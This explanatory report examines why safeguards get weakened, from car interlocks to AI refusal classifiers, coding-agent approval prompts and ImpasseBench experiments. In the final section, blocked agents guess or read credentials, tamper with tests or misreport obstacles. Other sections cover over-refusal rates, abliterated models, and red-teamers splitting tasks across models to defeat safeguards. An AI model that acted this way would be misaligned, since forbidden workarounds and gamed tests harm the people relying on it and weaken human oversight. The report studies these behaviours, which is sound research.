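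Volvo's automatic emergency braking could have acted independently, but it was off whenever Uber's computer was driving, and sources differ on why. Insurance Journal reports Uber's explanation that this would "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", which suggests a concern about unnecessary braking. IEEE Spectrum attributes the shutoff to the risk that Volvo's radars would interfere with Uber's sensors. If so, the system's false alarm rate did not affect the decision.

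In draft testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB focuses more on management. It describes an inadequate safety culture at Uber's self-driving unit, with weak risk management and too little oversight of the operators. It also criticises Uber for switching off Volvo's collision warning and braking without fully replacing their functions. Uber relied largely on the operator to fill the gap. It suspended its road tests after the crash.

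### Blocking, exits and causes

| | Seat-belt interlock | Guam altitude warning | Uber's emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of safeguard | Block | Warning | Block, in that braking stops the car from driving on |
| Permitted action when it intervened | Buckle up, unless the device was faulty | Any | Continue once the road was clear |
| Who weakened it | Congress, after many owners had done so | FAA | Uber |
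| Evidence on frequency | Surveys of defeat and malfunction, but no count of blocks | "Numerous" nuisance alerts | False alarms, with no published rate |
| Other causes | Discomfort, dislike of compulsion, air-bag politics | Poor management | Poor tracking, possible radar interference, weak safety culture |

None of these safeguards was clearly lost because of a deadlock. The altitude warning could not cause one, the interlock caused one only when it malfunctioned or when someone needed to run the engine with nobody belted, and a car that brakes for a false alarm can drive on afterwards. The cases do support the broader claim that people weaken safeguards that interrupt them too often.

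In each case, a partial intervention would have cut the nuisance without giving up most of the protection. The Transportation Research Board points out that the 1974 interlock did not let drivers idle the engine or move slowly without a belt. Allowing both would have removed some of the false blocks, though not the discomfort. Uber could have programmed the car to brake gently during the second in which it withheld full braking. At Guam, the warning could have been silenced only in the places where it was usually wrong.

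The Guam case has the most direct evidence that frequent interventions motivated a decision, and the interlock case has the best measurements of how people responded, but neither has both. In the Uber case, false alarms explain the one-second delay fairly well but may not explain the loss of Volvo's braking.

The cases also differ in whether the people bothered by the safeguard were the ones it protected. Drivers who disliked the interlock were mostly giving up their own protection. At Guam and in Tempe, people weakened the safeguards to reduce false alarms in their own work, and the passengers and the pedestrian who depended on those safeguards had no say.

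Three cases are too few to show how often institutions remove a safeguard because it intervenes frequently, and Guam and Tempe, like much of Rasmussen's evidence, came to light only because of accidents.

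## Do users abandon AI models that refuse too much?

Someone who dislikes an AI model's refusals can switch to a competitor in seconds, whereas a driver who disliked the 1974 seat-belt interlock could hardly buy a new car without one. Users can't dismantle the safeguards of a model that runs on the developer's servers, so they can only reword the request, give up or leave. *Over-refusal*, a model's refusal of harmless requests, is a kind of false blocking. If false blocking pushes people to get away from safeguards, models that over-refuse often should lose users to models that don't.

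### Two sources of false refusals

Some over-refusal comes from the model itself. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, but these share many words with harmless ones, so a model may learn to react to the wording instead of the purpose. In 2023, Federico Bianchi and colleagues added safety examples to the training data of Llama models. A few hundred examples made the models much safer, but with too many, the models began to refuse safe requests that resembled unsafe ones.

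Over-refusal can also come from a *classifier*, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it scores as too dangerous. Setting a low threshold for blocking catches more disguised attempts to get dangerous help but also blocks more harmless requests.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an extreme case. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. It had concluded that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the release by weeks or months. It expected the blocks to frustrate legitimate users.

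A developer can reduce false blocks by raising the threshold, which lets more dangerous requests through, or by making the classifier better at telling dangerous requests from benign ones. In August 2026 Anthropic tried the second approach. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, added detailed exceptions for benign uses, and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology-related blocks fell by about 85%. If the new version still catches nearly everything it should, at least about 85% of the earlier blocks were false by Anthropic's standard.

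### How often do current models over-refuse?

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look dangerous. They usually test the same model on harmful prompts too, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by answering everything. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process (end a running program), and 200 unsafe ones. One version of Llama 2 refused more than a third of the safe prompts. OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues published in 2024, contains 80,000 harmless prompts of this kind, generated by AI models. Models that rejected more of its toxic prompts also tended to reject more of the harmless ones.

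Recent rates are far lower. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safety, gives results for sensitive requests in seven languages. The test covers the bare model, which software developers use through the API, and the model on claude.ai, where it receives Anthropic's standing instructions.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely (API) | Harmful requests handled safely (claude.ai) | Harmless requests refused (API) | Harmless requests refused (claude.ai) |
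|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The website's instructions made every model handle harmful requests better but also refuse more harmless ones. The increase in over-refusal was small, at least for Fable 5.1, which refused one more harmless request in 300 and safely handled nearly five percentage points more of the harmful requests.

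The rates for 2025 models were similar. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, lists 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic keeps updating its tests, so comparing these figures with the newer ones doesn't show a trend. The trade-off can be sharper in particular fields. On cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

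Even if a model almost never over-refuses, most of the people it refuses could be harmless. In the earlier formula for the share of blocks that are false, f is the over-refusal rate and c is roughly the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely. With the website figures for Fable 5.1, about 77% of refusals are false if one sensitive request in 1,000 is harmful, and about 25% are false if one in 100 is harmful.

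These tests also leave out the classifiers. In a test of the model alone, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on the API, yet Anthropic launched it with almost all biology questions blocked. How often any safeguard intervenes matters more to users. Anthropic put this at under 5% of sessions for Fable 5, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found 2% in its tests. But the rate varies widely between users. In its help pages, Anthropic tells people who use Fable 5 or 5.1 for routine security work to expect high rates, and it doesn't recommend either model for professional biology research.

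Evasive answers may not count as refusals either, though they may leave a user no better off than a refusal would. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 dodged sensitive political or social questions, or answered them too cautiously, slightly more often than most of Anthropic's recent models.

### Why some people run their own models

Some people avoid a developer's filters by running an *open-weight* model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own hardware. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied why members of r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum, do this. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to group the posts by topic, and picked the most discussed posts from 23 relevant topics. One researcher read and coded the sample. The paper gives the sample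 size as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another.

Members also complained about refusals. They criticised the "paternalistic" filters of commercial models, and one compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used models without such limits for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things. Some wanted open-weight models to refuse less too. When someone posted to ask what people wanted from a future version of Google's Gemma, the suggestions included looser content filters.

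But members had other reasons that had nothing to do with refusals:

- *Reliability.* One member's workflow broke when a company changed its model without notice.
- *Privacy.* Another used a model in therapy and could not send patients' data to an outside company.
- *Cost.* A third calculated that processing eight billion tokens (word fragments) at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest commercial provider.

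Members also had strong reasons to stay with commercial models. They complained about difficult installation, weaker performance in many languages and the price of hardware. One estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared with using OpenAI's models. In the earlier decision model, these obstacles are a large one-off effort E, which may keep many people using a model whose refusals annoy them.

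Lee and colleagues don't report how many people gave each reason, so we can't tell which reasons were most common. The study covers only people interested in local models, so it probably leaves out most people who switched between commercial models because of refusals or who put up with the refusals. The data also end before Anthropic released any of the models in the table above.

A study of Chatbot Arena comes closer to measuring how users react to refusals. On this website, users compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. Stefan Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons and found that answers which refused on ethical grounds won much less often than ordinary answers. The penalty was smaller when the request was highly sensitive or the refusal was detailed. Users can vote against a refusal without giving up a model, so these results don't show that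 anyone changed models.

No public usage, survey or switching data seem to separate refusals from the other reasons people leave. Anthropic could probably use its own records to test whether refusals drive people away. Its August update removed most biology blocks, so the company could check whether retention on Fable 5 then rose more among people who ask about biology than among people who ask about other things.

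### Uncensored models and what their popularity measures

Other people dismantle the safeguard by altering an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses, then publish the result as an "uncensored" model. 10a Labs, a security company that also tests safeguards for Anthropic, counted these models in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Its researchers searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and had an AI model classify 17,727 candidates. They found 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies.

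They also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend such models. General-purpose chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing tools 16%. The rest included role-play, storytelling and coding tools.

Demand for unrestricted models comes partly from people whose requests other models rightly refuse, so these numbers don't measure how much over-refusal annoys people. 10a Labs classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning that their purpose was hacking, fraud, malware or other content that safeguards exist to prevent, and the other 75% as ambiguous. An ambiguous chatbot might serve a novelist whose murder scenes other models refuse to write, or someone who wants help with a real murder. Even if applications were a good proxy for users, over-refusal could therefore account for almost any share of demand below 75%.

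The 1,643 applications are a poor proxy for how many users abandon models that refuse too much. Together they had just over 11,600 "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or about seven each, so many may have hardly any users. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, but 10a Labs found that this growth came after the models became easier for developers to obtain and run. That change can explain such a rise even if false refusals did not increase.

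The report has better evidence that this kind of dismantling lasts. An uncensored model stays available after its original publisher removes it because copies exist in many places. A developer who later fixes a model's over-refusal cannot restore the old safeguards in those copies.

### What else changes when refusals go

People who choose an uncensored model to avoid false refusals might expect it to behave otherwise like the original. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this on a task that no model refused. He gave models identical briefings on 60 companies listed on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and asked whether each share would rise or fall. Weekly share prices are nearly unpredictable, so a consistent difference between models should reflect their inclination to predict a rise or a fall more than their skill.

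The experiment used a Gemma model, a Qwen model, and a version of each that the same publisher had modified to remove refusals. Each of the four models made five predictions per week for each of 60 companies over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 decisions.

| Effect of removing refusals | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the share would rise | +12.2 percentage points | +7.4 percentage points |
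| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the model's statement against its own decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words in that statement | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |

Both altered models were more optimistic than the originals. A rising market doesn't explain this, because the originals had the same evidence and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. Confidence rose in one altered model and fell in the other, so a person could not have guessed one change from the other. None of the models showed any skill at predicting prices.

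Fafuła is an independent researcher, and his paper is a draft about one task, in Polish, with altered models from a single publisher. The data clearly confirmed only one of his three preregistered hypotheses, the one about optimism. The result for words of doubt is exploratory because he finalised the word list late. The altered models might also sound more optimistic simply because they are more agreeable. Still, a shift of 7 to 12 points on a task without any refusals is good evidence that removing refusals can have side effects. A user who adopts such a model for an AI agent may avoid visible false refusals but introduce other changes that are much harder to notice.

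### Partial answers

Developers have tried to keep users from leaving by giving models alternatives to outright refusal. The simplest is to answer the safe part of a request. In August 2025, OpenAI described a training method called *safe-completions*. Earlier training taught models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. The new method scores the answer instead, multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score.

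Suppose someone asks how to open a particular kind of lock without the key. The rewards might be as follows, using invented scores between 0 and 1.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| How such locks work, and how to find a locksmith | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The product is high only if both scores are reasonably high, so the general answer scores higher than both the refusal and the full instructions. OpenAI used safe-completions for GPT-5 and reported that, compared with training models to refuse, the method improved safety on requests with both good and bad uses, made the remaining failures less severe, and made the models substantially more helpful. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they didn't measure whether users stayed.

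One objection to partial answers is that they can reveal too much. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests on the API less safely than Opus 5, mostly because of how it answered questions about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one test, it declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to make the injection safer. Anthropic graded these answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use, so some people would consider them good.

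People can also combine partial answers from different models. Testers at Trajectory Labs, whom Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to reproduce known software attacks. They never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by splitting the task into harmless-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own, in which case Fable 5.1's partial answers added little.

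Partial answers could also make over-refusal harder to measure. If a chemist needs an exact figure and receives a general explanation, a test that counts refusals will record a success, even though the chemist still can't proceed with the task.

### Handing the request to another model

Instead of giving a partial answer, Anthropic can have a less capable model respond to the whole request. This is called *fallback*. Artificial Analysis, for example, lists Claude Opus 5.5 in a configuration "with fallback", so its score there is for a system that may include answers from another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains what happens when a classifier flags a request:

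| Subject of the request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 takes over | Opus 4.8 takes over |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | No fallback | Opus 5 takes over |
| Certain work on developing frontier language models | No fallback | Opus 5 takes over |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

Anthropic's apps switch to the weaker model automatically unless the user turns this off. They show a notice explaining the switch and a label naming the model that answered. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or send it to the weaker model manually. Software that uses the API receives a refusal unless its developer has set up a fallback. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says the response identifies which classifier blocked the request,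 so the software can distinguish this from a refusal by the model itself.

The value of this exit depends on the second model. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic presents Opus 5 as equal to or better than Fable 5 on many practical tasks, at half the price. Someone whose question about a blood test goes from Fable 5 to Opus 5 will probably lose very little. A virologist may lose a lot, since Anthropic chose Opus 5 for these requests because it is less capable in biology. If the second model's safeguards also block the request, the user still gets no answer.

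Fallback also has practical drawbacks. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch to the weaker model. The conversation stays there until the user switches back, and the same safeguard may then act again because the original request is still in the conversation. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, to deter coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It charges only in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest, but a legitimate user may still have to pay for a false block.

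Anthropic advises users that editing a message before retrying "often helps". A nurse whose question is blocked can legitimately get past the block by adding that it concerns a patient's prescription. Someone concealing a harmful purpose can make the same edit to bypass the classifier, which sees only the text.

Users also objected when a safeguard acted without notice. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Fable 5 initially switched models silently, and that Anthropic apologised on 11 June 2026, two days after the launch, and made the switch visible. The change was probably narrower, because Anthropic's list of corrections to the system card mentions only the safeguard on developing frontier language models. Anthropic replaced that safeguard with the kind of fallback to an Opus model that it already used for other subjects. Either way, Anthropic kept a restriction and changed how it worked, which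 Congress did not do with the seat-belt interlock.

### Vetted access for professionals

Fallback is least useful to professionals whose legitimate work resembles an attack. For them, Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. Organisations whose applications it approves can use certain models with fewer restrictions. In terms of the earlier formula, Anthropic can set a different threshold for this group because its share of dangerous requests is probably much lower.

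A researcher who is wrongly blocked today has to apply for looser restrictions and wait for approval. The access programmes may also lag behind new models. Opus 5.5 was not part of the cybersecurity programme in September 2026, so a verified security team had to choose between the newer model and the looser restrictions. The life sciences programme is for organisations, which may exclude independent researchers and students. Approved accounts also create a security risk, because a criminal who steals one gets the looser restrictions. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many applicants it accepts, how long they wait, or whether approval makes them less likely to leave.

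Narrower rules can help without requiring users to apply for access. Since Opus 5, Anthropic has let everyone use its models to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly benefits defenders. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers benefit more, though some people have innocent reasons for it. To test the effect, Anthropic sampled real security-related sessions with older models and had an AI model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, and caught all the harmful examples in a separate test. They blocked more of the defensive sessions than Opus 5's did because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a model with greater hacking ability.

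## Do people who supervise AI agents switch off the approval checks?

Developers can turn off an AI coding agent's main safety check in its settings, and the company that makes the agent can count how many do. Figures on bypassing are therefore unusually detailed for coding agents, although most come from companies that sell the agents.

### How a coding agent asks for permission

A coding agent proposes commands, and the program around it runs them on the developer's computer. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent in Claude Code's manual mode starts with read-only permission. It can run a few harmless commands, such as listing the files in a folder, without asking. Before the agent edits a file, runs a test or executes any other command, the program shows the developer the proposed action and waits. The developer can refuse it, approve it once, or allow it from then on.

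| Developer's choice | What the agent may then do without asking | What happens to the check |
|---|---|---|
| Single approval | Nothing new | It stays as it was |
| Narrow lasting rule | For example, run a code formatter | It stays, with fewer needless questions |
| Broad lasting rule | For example, run any Python program | It stays, but almost any command can get round it |
| Mode without questions | Everything | It is off for that session |

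Each approval question blocks the agent, but the user can quickly get past it. A rule that approves a broad range of actions in advance bypasses the check, while the mode with no approval questions, which Anthropic calls "bypass permissions", dismantles it.

Under the decision model from earlier in the report, even such a small interruption can be reason enough to remove the check. Suppose a question takes ten seconds of attention, and a lasting rule takes ten seconds longer to set up than a single approval. The developer recovers those extra ten seconds the next time the question would have appeared. Developers rarely have to look for this option, because Claude Code offers to add a rule when they keep approving similar actions.

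In the blog post *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer says he was releasing software to customers when Claude Code asked for the fourteenth time whether it could read some logs, which he had already approved several times in that session. He first wrote narrow rules for individual commands, which would have kept more of the approval check, but they failed when the agent joined several commands together. After a week, he allowed every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) except those on a forbidden list.

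### How to read a 97% approval rate

Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and 97%, according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests many users are approving by reflex.

But a high approval rate can be appropriate, just as doctors can be right to override a high share of drug warnings, and close to 97% of requests may well be safe. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes an AI reviewer for Cursor, a rival coding tool. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and many of the safest actions never reach it because other rules already allow them. If its judgement is roughly right, a fully attentive person would approve about 96% of the same actions. The approval rate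 alone therefore can't show whether someone reads every request or hardly any.

The fall in refusals from 7% to 3% is also ambiguous. People may have become less attentive, newer models may propose fewer commands that deserve refusal, and the two posts may have counted refusals differently.

Anthropic contrasts the 3% with the 39% rejection rate for plans, which the agent can present for approval before it starts work. This shows that users push back when they have something substantial to judge. However, a developer may reject a plan because it is clumsy or incomplete, and most single commands give no such reason, so the gap would exist even if people read both with equal care.

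### One dangerous command per session

To find out whether people pay attention to approval prompts, researchers need to know how often people reject the requests they should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what it described to them as a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm.

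Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous commands. The automatic classifier that Anthropic now offers in place of approval prompts blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

The decline is consistent with repetition wearing down attention, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the command. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

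The low overall rate has other possible explanations too. The testers had no stake in the code, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer whose own database was at risk might have looked harder. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic was also testing a product it sells, and it chose which commands counted as clearly dangerous. Simon Willison, an independent developer, still finds the basic result believable and says confirmation fatigue is real.

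Data from actual use suggest the same, though less directly. Anthropic had a model re-grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier, the agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. The rates across all sessions must be much lower, since these had been flagged. Some of the harmful commands may also have run under a lasting approval rule, without anyone seeing a prompt.

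A smaller independent experiment found much better supervision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. They were also selective, as 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight but only 35% let it read private messages.

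Yan's participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. Their prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the prompts deserved suspicion, and they spent less than two and a half minutes in total making decisions. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single bad command among many technical ones. The two results suggest that people can supervise an agent reasonably well for a short time when they understand the requests and expect some to be wrong, but few working developers are in that position.

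### Rules that admit almost any command

Inattentive approval leaves the check in place. Other users remove the questions deliberately, and Anthropic's figures from Claude Code cover several ways of doing so:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users with a hand-made rule allowing some shell commands (June 2026) | 49.5% |
| Users who have ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
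| Interactive sessions that start in bypass mode | 25% |

The first share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter, which is a program that runs code in a language such as Python. A rule that allows Python allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or start any other program. The wording suggests that both percentages refer to all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad. If they refer only to users with a rule, about half did.

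The 62% is a weaker measure of dismantling because it includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command. The 25% is the most direct measure, though it counts sessions, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions and that this share rose steadily with experience.

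The security company UpGuard (2026) offers an outside check. It collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub.

| Permission | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Search for files with a command that can also run other programs | 29.0% |
| Delete files | 22.2% |
| Run any Python code | 14.5% |
| Run any JavaScript code through Node.js | 14.4% |
| Open a shell and run anything | 2.6% |
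| At least one rule that forbids something | 1.1% |

These shares are lower than Anthropic's for interpreters, but the two sources measure different things. Each file belongs to one project, and a developer may have many. People who publish settings that others keep private may also be less careful than average, and those who never saved a permission may have no file. UpGuard sells security services, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. Even so, its count confirms that broad rules are common. This is partly because a rule has to cover slightly different versions of a command to be useful, so the program may propose one that covers the command with any arguments. Once a developer accepts the rule, it stays until someone deletes it.

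Switching off the approval checks isn't always reckless. Some developers run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, so the checks add little protection. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the bypass sessions took place in a sandbox.

Other coding tools have created similar pressure. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of OpenAI's Codex previously had to choose between frequent approvals and a "Full Access" mode that removed friction "at the expense of oversight", so avoiding the pointless questions meant losing the useful ones too. At Cursor, Gomes and McPeak report that roughly 40% of ag actions had been blocked for some business customers. Neither company seems to have published how many users removed the checks. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and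 Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, so the lack of a good middle option extends beyond one company.

### What developers report about their own habits

In two independent surveys from 2026, developers reported how they handle permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed others, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

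About 77% of these developers said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 22.4% refuse to give blanket permission. Skimming harmless requests is sensible if people can recognise the dangerous ones at a glance. The 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that they often can't, or that developers overestimate how carefully they read.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, from reading secret files to running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. For any single type the share was between 21% and 36%, so by their own account most developers were careful about most types of action.

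General carelessness doesn't explain why developers approved actions without close review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, and the difference was not significant. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some other difference between the groups is a more likely explanation than hearing about problems making people careless, but the result gives little support to the idea that warnings about risk will make people read the prompts.

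### Inattention and removal compared

The coverage formula from earlier in the report gives a rough idea of which failure matters more. If people stop 13.6% of dangerous commands when prompted, and a quarter of sessions run without prompts, the prompts stop 0.136 × 0.75, or about 10%, of all dangerous commands. Banning bypass mode would raise that only to 13.6%. If people caught 59.6%, as in Yan's experiment, the ban would raise coverage from about 45% to 60%. The calculation ignores broad rules and assumes that dangerous commands are equally common in both kinds of session, but it shows that forcing people to keep the prompts achieves little if they don't read them.

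Inattention also gives people less reason to keep the approval checks. Someone who already approves everything without looking loses almost no protection by switching them off, and saves time.

Showing people fewer prompts may not make them more attentive. In Yan's experiment, a second group of 35 participants wrote standing rules in advance for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they mostly wanted to keep the prompts, though they had not yet experienced them. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve everything. The groups aren't fully comparable, because those who chose "never" saw no prompts for that category and Yan recruited some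 of the second group later. Eighteen prompts are also too few to cause much fatigue, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a large reduction would help someone who sees hundreds a day.

Developers who switch off approval checks don't necessarily stop supervising. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and more often corrected it after it had finished. Anthropic's own study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users interrupted in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, though the experienced users also approved more actions automatically. Some of them have apparently stopped approving each step and instead watch the work and step in. That can catch an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a command that deletes a database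 may finish before anyone can interrupt it.

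## Do AI agents work around blocks when no permitted action advances the task?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some AI agents in a task deadlock, where no permitted action advances the task, tried forbidden routes or gave false accounts of what had gone wrong. The model of why a technician disables a safeguard doesn't apply directly to agents, because they don't get tired of approval questions or stay late when a check slows them down.

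### Pressure from training

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Chen and colleagues point out that the reward can be for code that passes the task's tests. Suppose a pass earns 1 and anything else earns 0. An agent that stops and truthfully reports an obstacle then earns nothing, while a workaround that gets the tests to pass one time in 20 earns 0.05 on average. Training therefore favours the workaround unless the developer penalises it or rewards the report. If a truthful report earned 0.2, reporting would earn more on average than a workaround with less than a 20% chance of success.

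The pressure on an agent differs from the pressure on a person in two ways. First, a technician gains more from a bypass the more blocks it will prevent, but an agent usually starts each task with no memory of earlier blocks, so they don't add to the pressure. A single block may still be enough to set off a workaround, and frequent blocks during training could matter because each one gives a workaround a chance to earn a reward. Second, an exit helps a person by making the permitted route easier, but adding one after training doesn't change the rewards that shaped the agent. The exit then works only if the model has learned when to hand a task over or follows instructions to do so.

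Chen and colleagues attribute agents' persistence to training to complete tasks, but they tested only already trained models and didn't vary the training. They apply the same explanation to an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) says the public investigations describe agents that kept looking for other routes after the ordinary ones had failed, which would fit a task deadlock. However, METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, which is a different cause from a blocked task.

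### Continuing after the evidence is in

The largest of these experiments is ImpasseBench, Chen and colleagues' test of obstructed coding agents described earlier. It combines 102 repair tasks from ten Python projects with twelve obstacles. The right response depends on the obstacle:

| Type of obstacle | Number | Example | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier | 6 | The agent may not change the source files | Ask for outside help |
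| Limit on testing | 3 | The agent can't read the test files | Save the repair and report that it is untested |
| Temporary fault | 2 | A command fails once | Try again |
| Mismatch | 1 | The reported bug isn't there | Report the mismatch |

To judge whether an agent stopped at the right time, the researchers marked the step at which its own commands had produced enough evidence that it needed help. Fixed rules for each obstacle determine this step, and the agent never sees them. For write-protected source files, the agent must have been refused a write and either seen who owns the files or failed to change their permissions. For a lost connection to the test environment, it must have had three failures in a row, because the temporary version of that fault clears after two. The rules are based on what the output displayed, which may differ from what the model inferred from it.

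Eight models made 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. In about half of the runs, the agent could use the tool described earlier to file a ticket for a human. In the other half, it could still finish by declaring its work unverified, so it always had a truthful way to stop.

Without the ticket tool, agents facing a persistent barrier gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 33.5% of the runs used up all 80 steps. In 3.8% of runs, the agent made at least one request that the researchers classed as unsafe, which meant guessing credentials, reading protected credentials, or tampering with the tests. This figure counts attempts, including those that were refused.

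Every unsafe request the researchers detected in these runs came after the evidence point. This is to be expected, since an agent has no reason to work around an obstacle before meeting it, and most of an average run came after that point. But the agents already had evidence that they needed help when they tried forbidden routes, so a lack of evidence doesn't explain why they tried them.

The models differed enormously:

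| Model | Used all 80 steps, without and with the ticket tool | Made an unsafe request, without and with the tool | Filed a ticket when it could |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% → 0% | 4.1% → 0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% → 0% | 0.4% → 0% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% → 0.5% | 4.2% → 0% | 93.7% |
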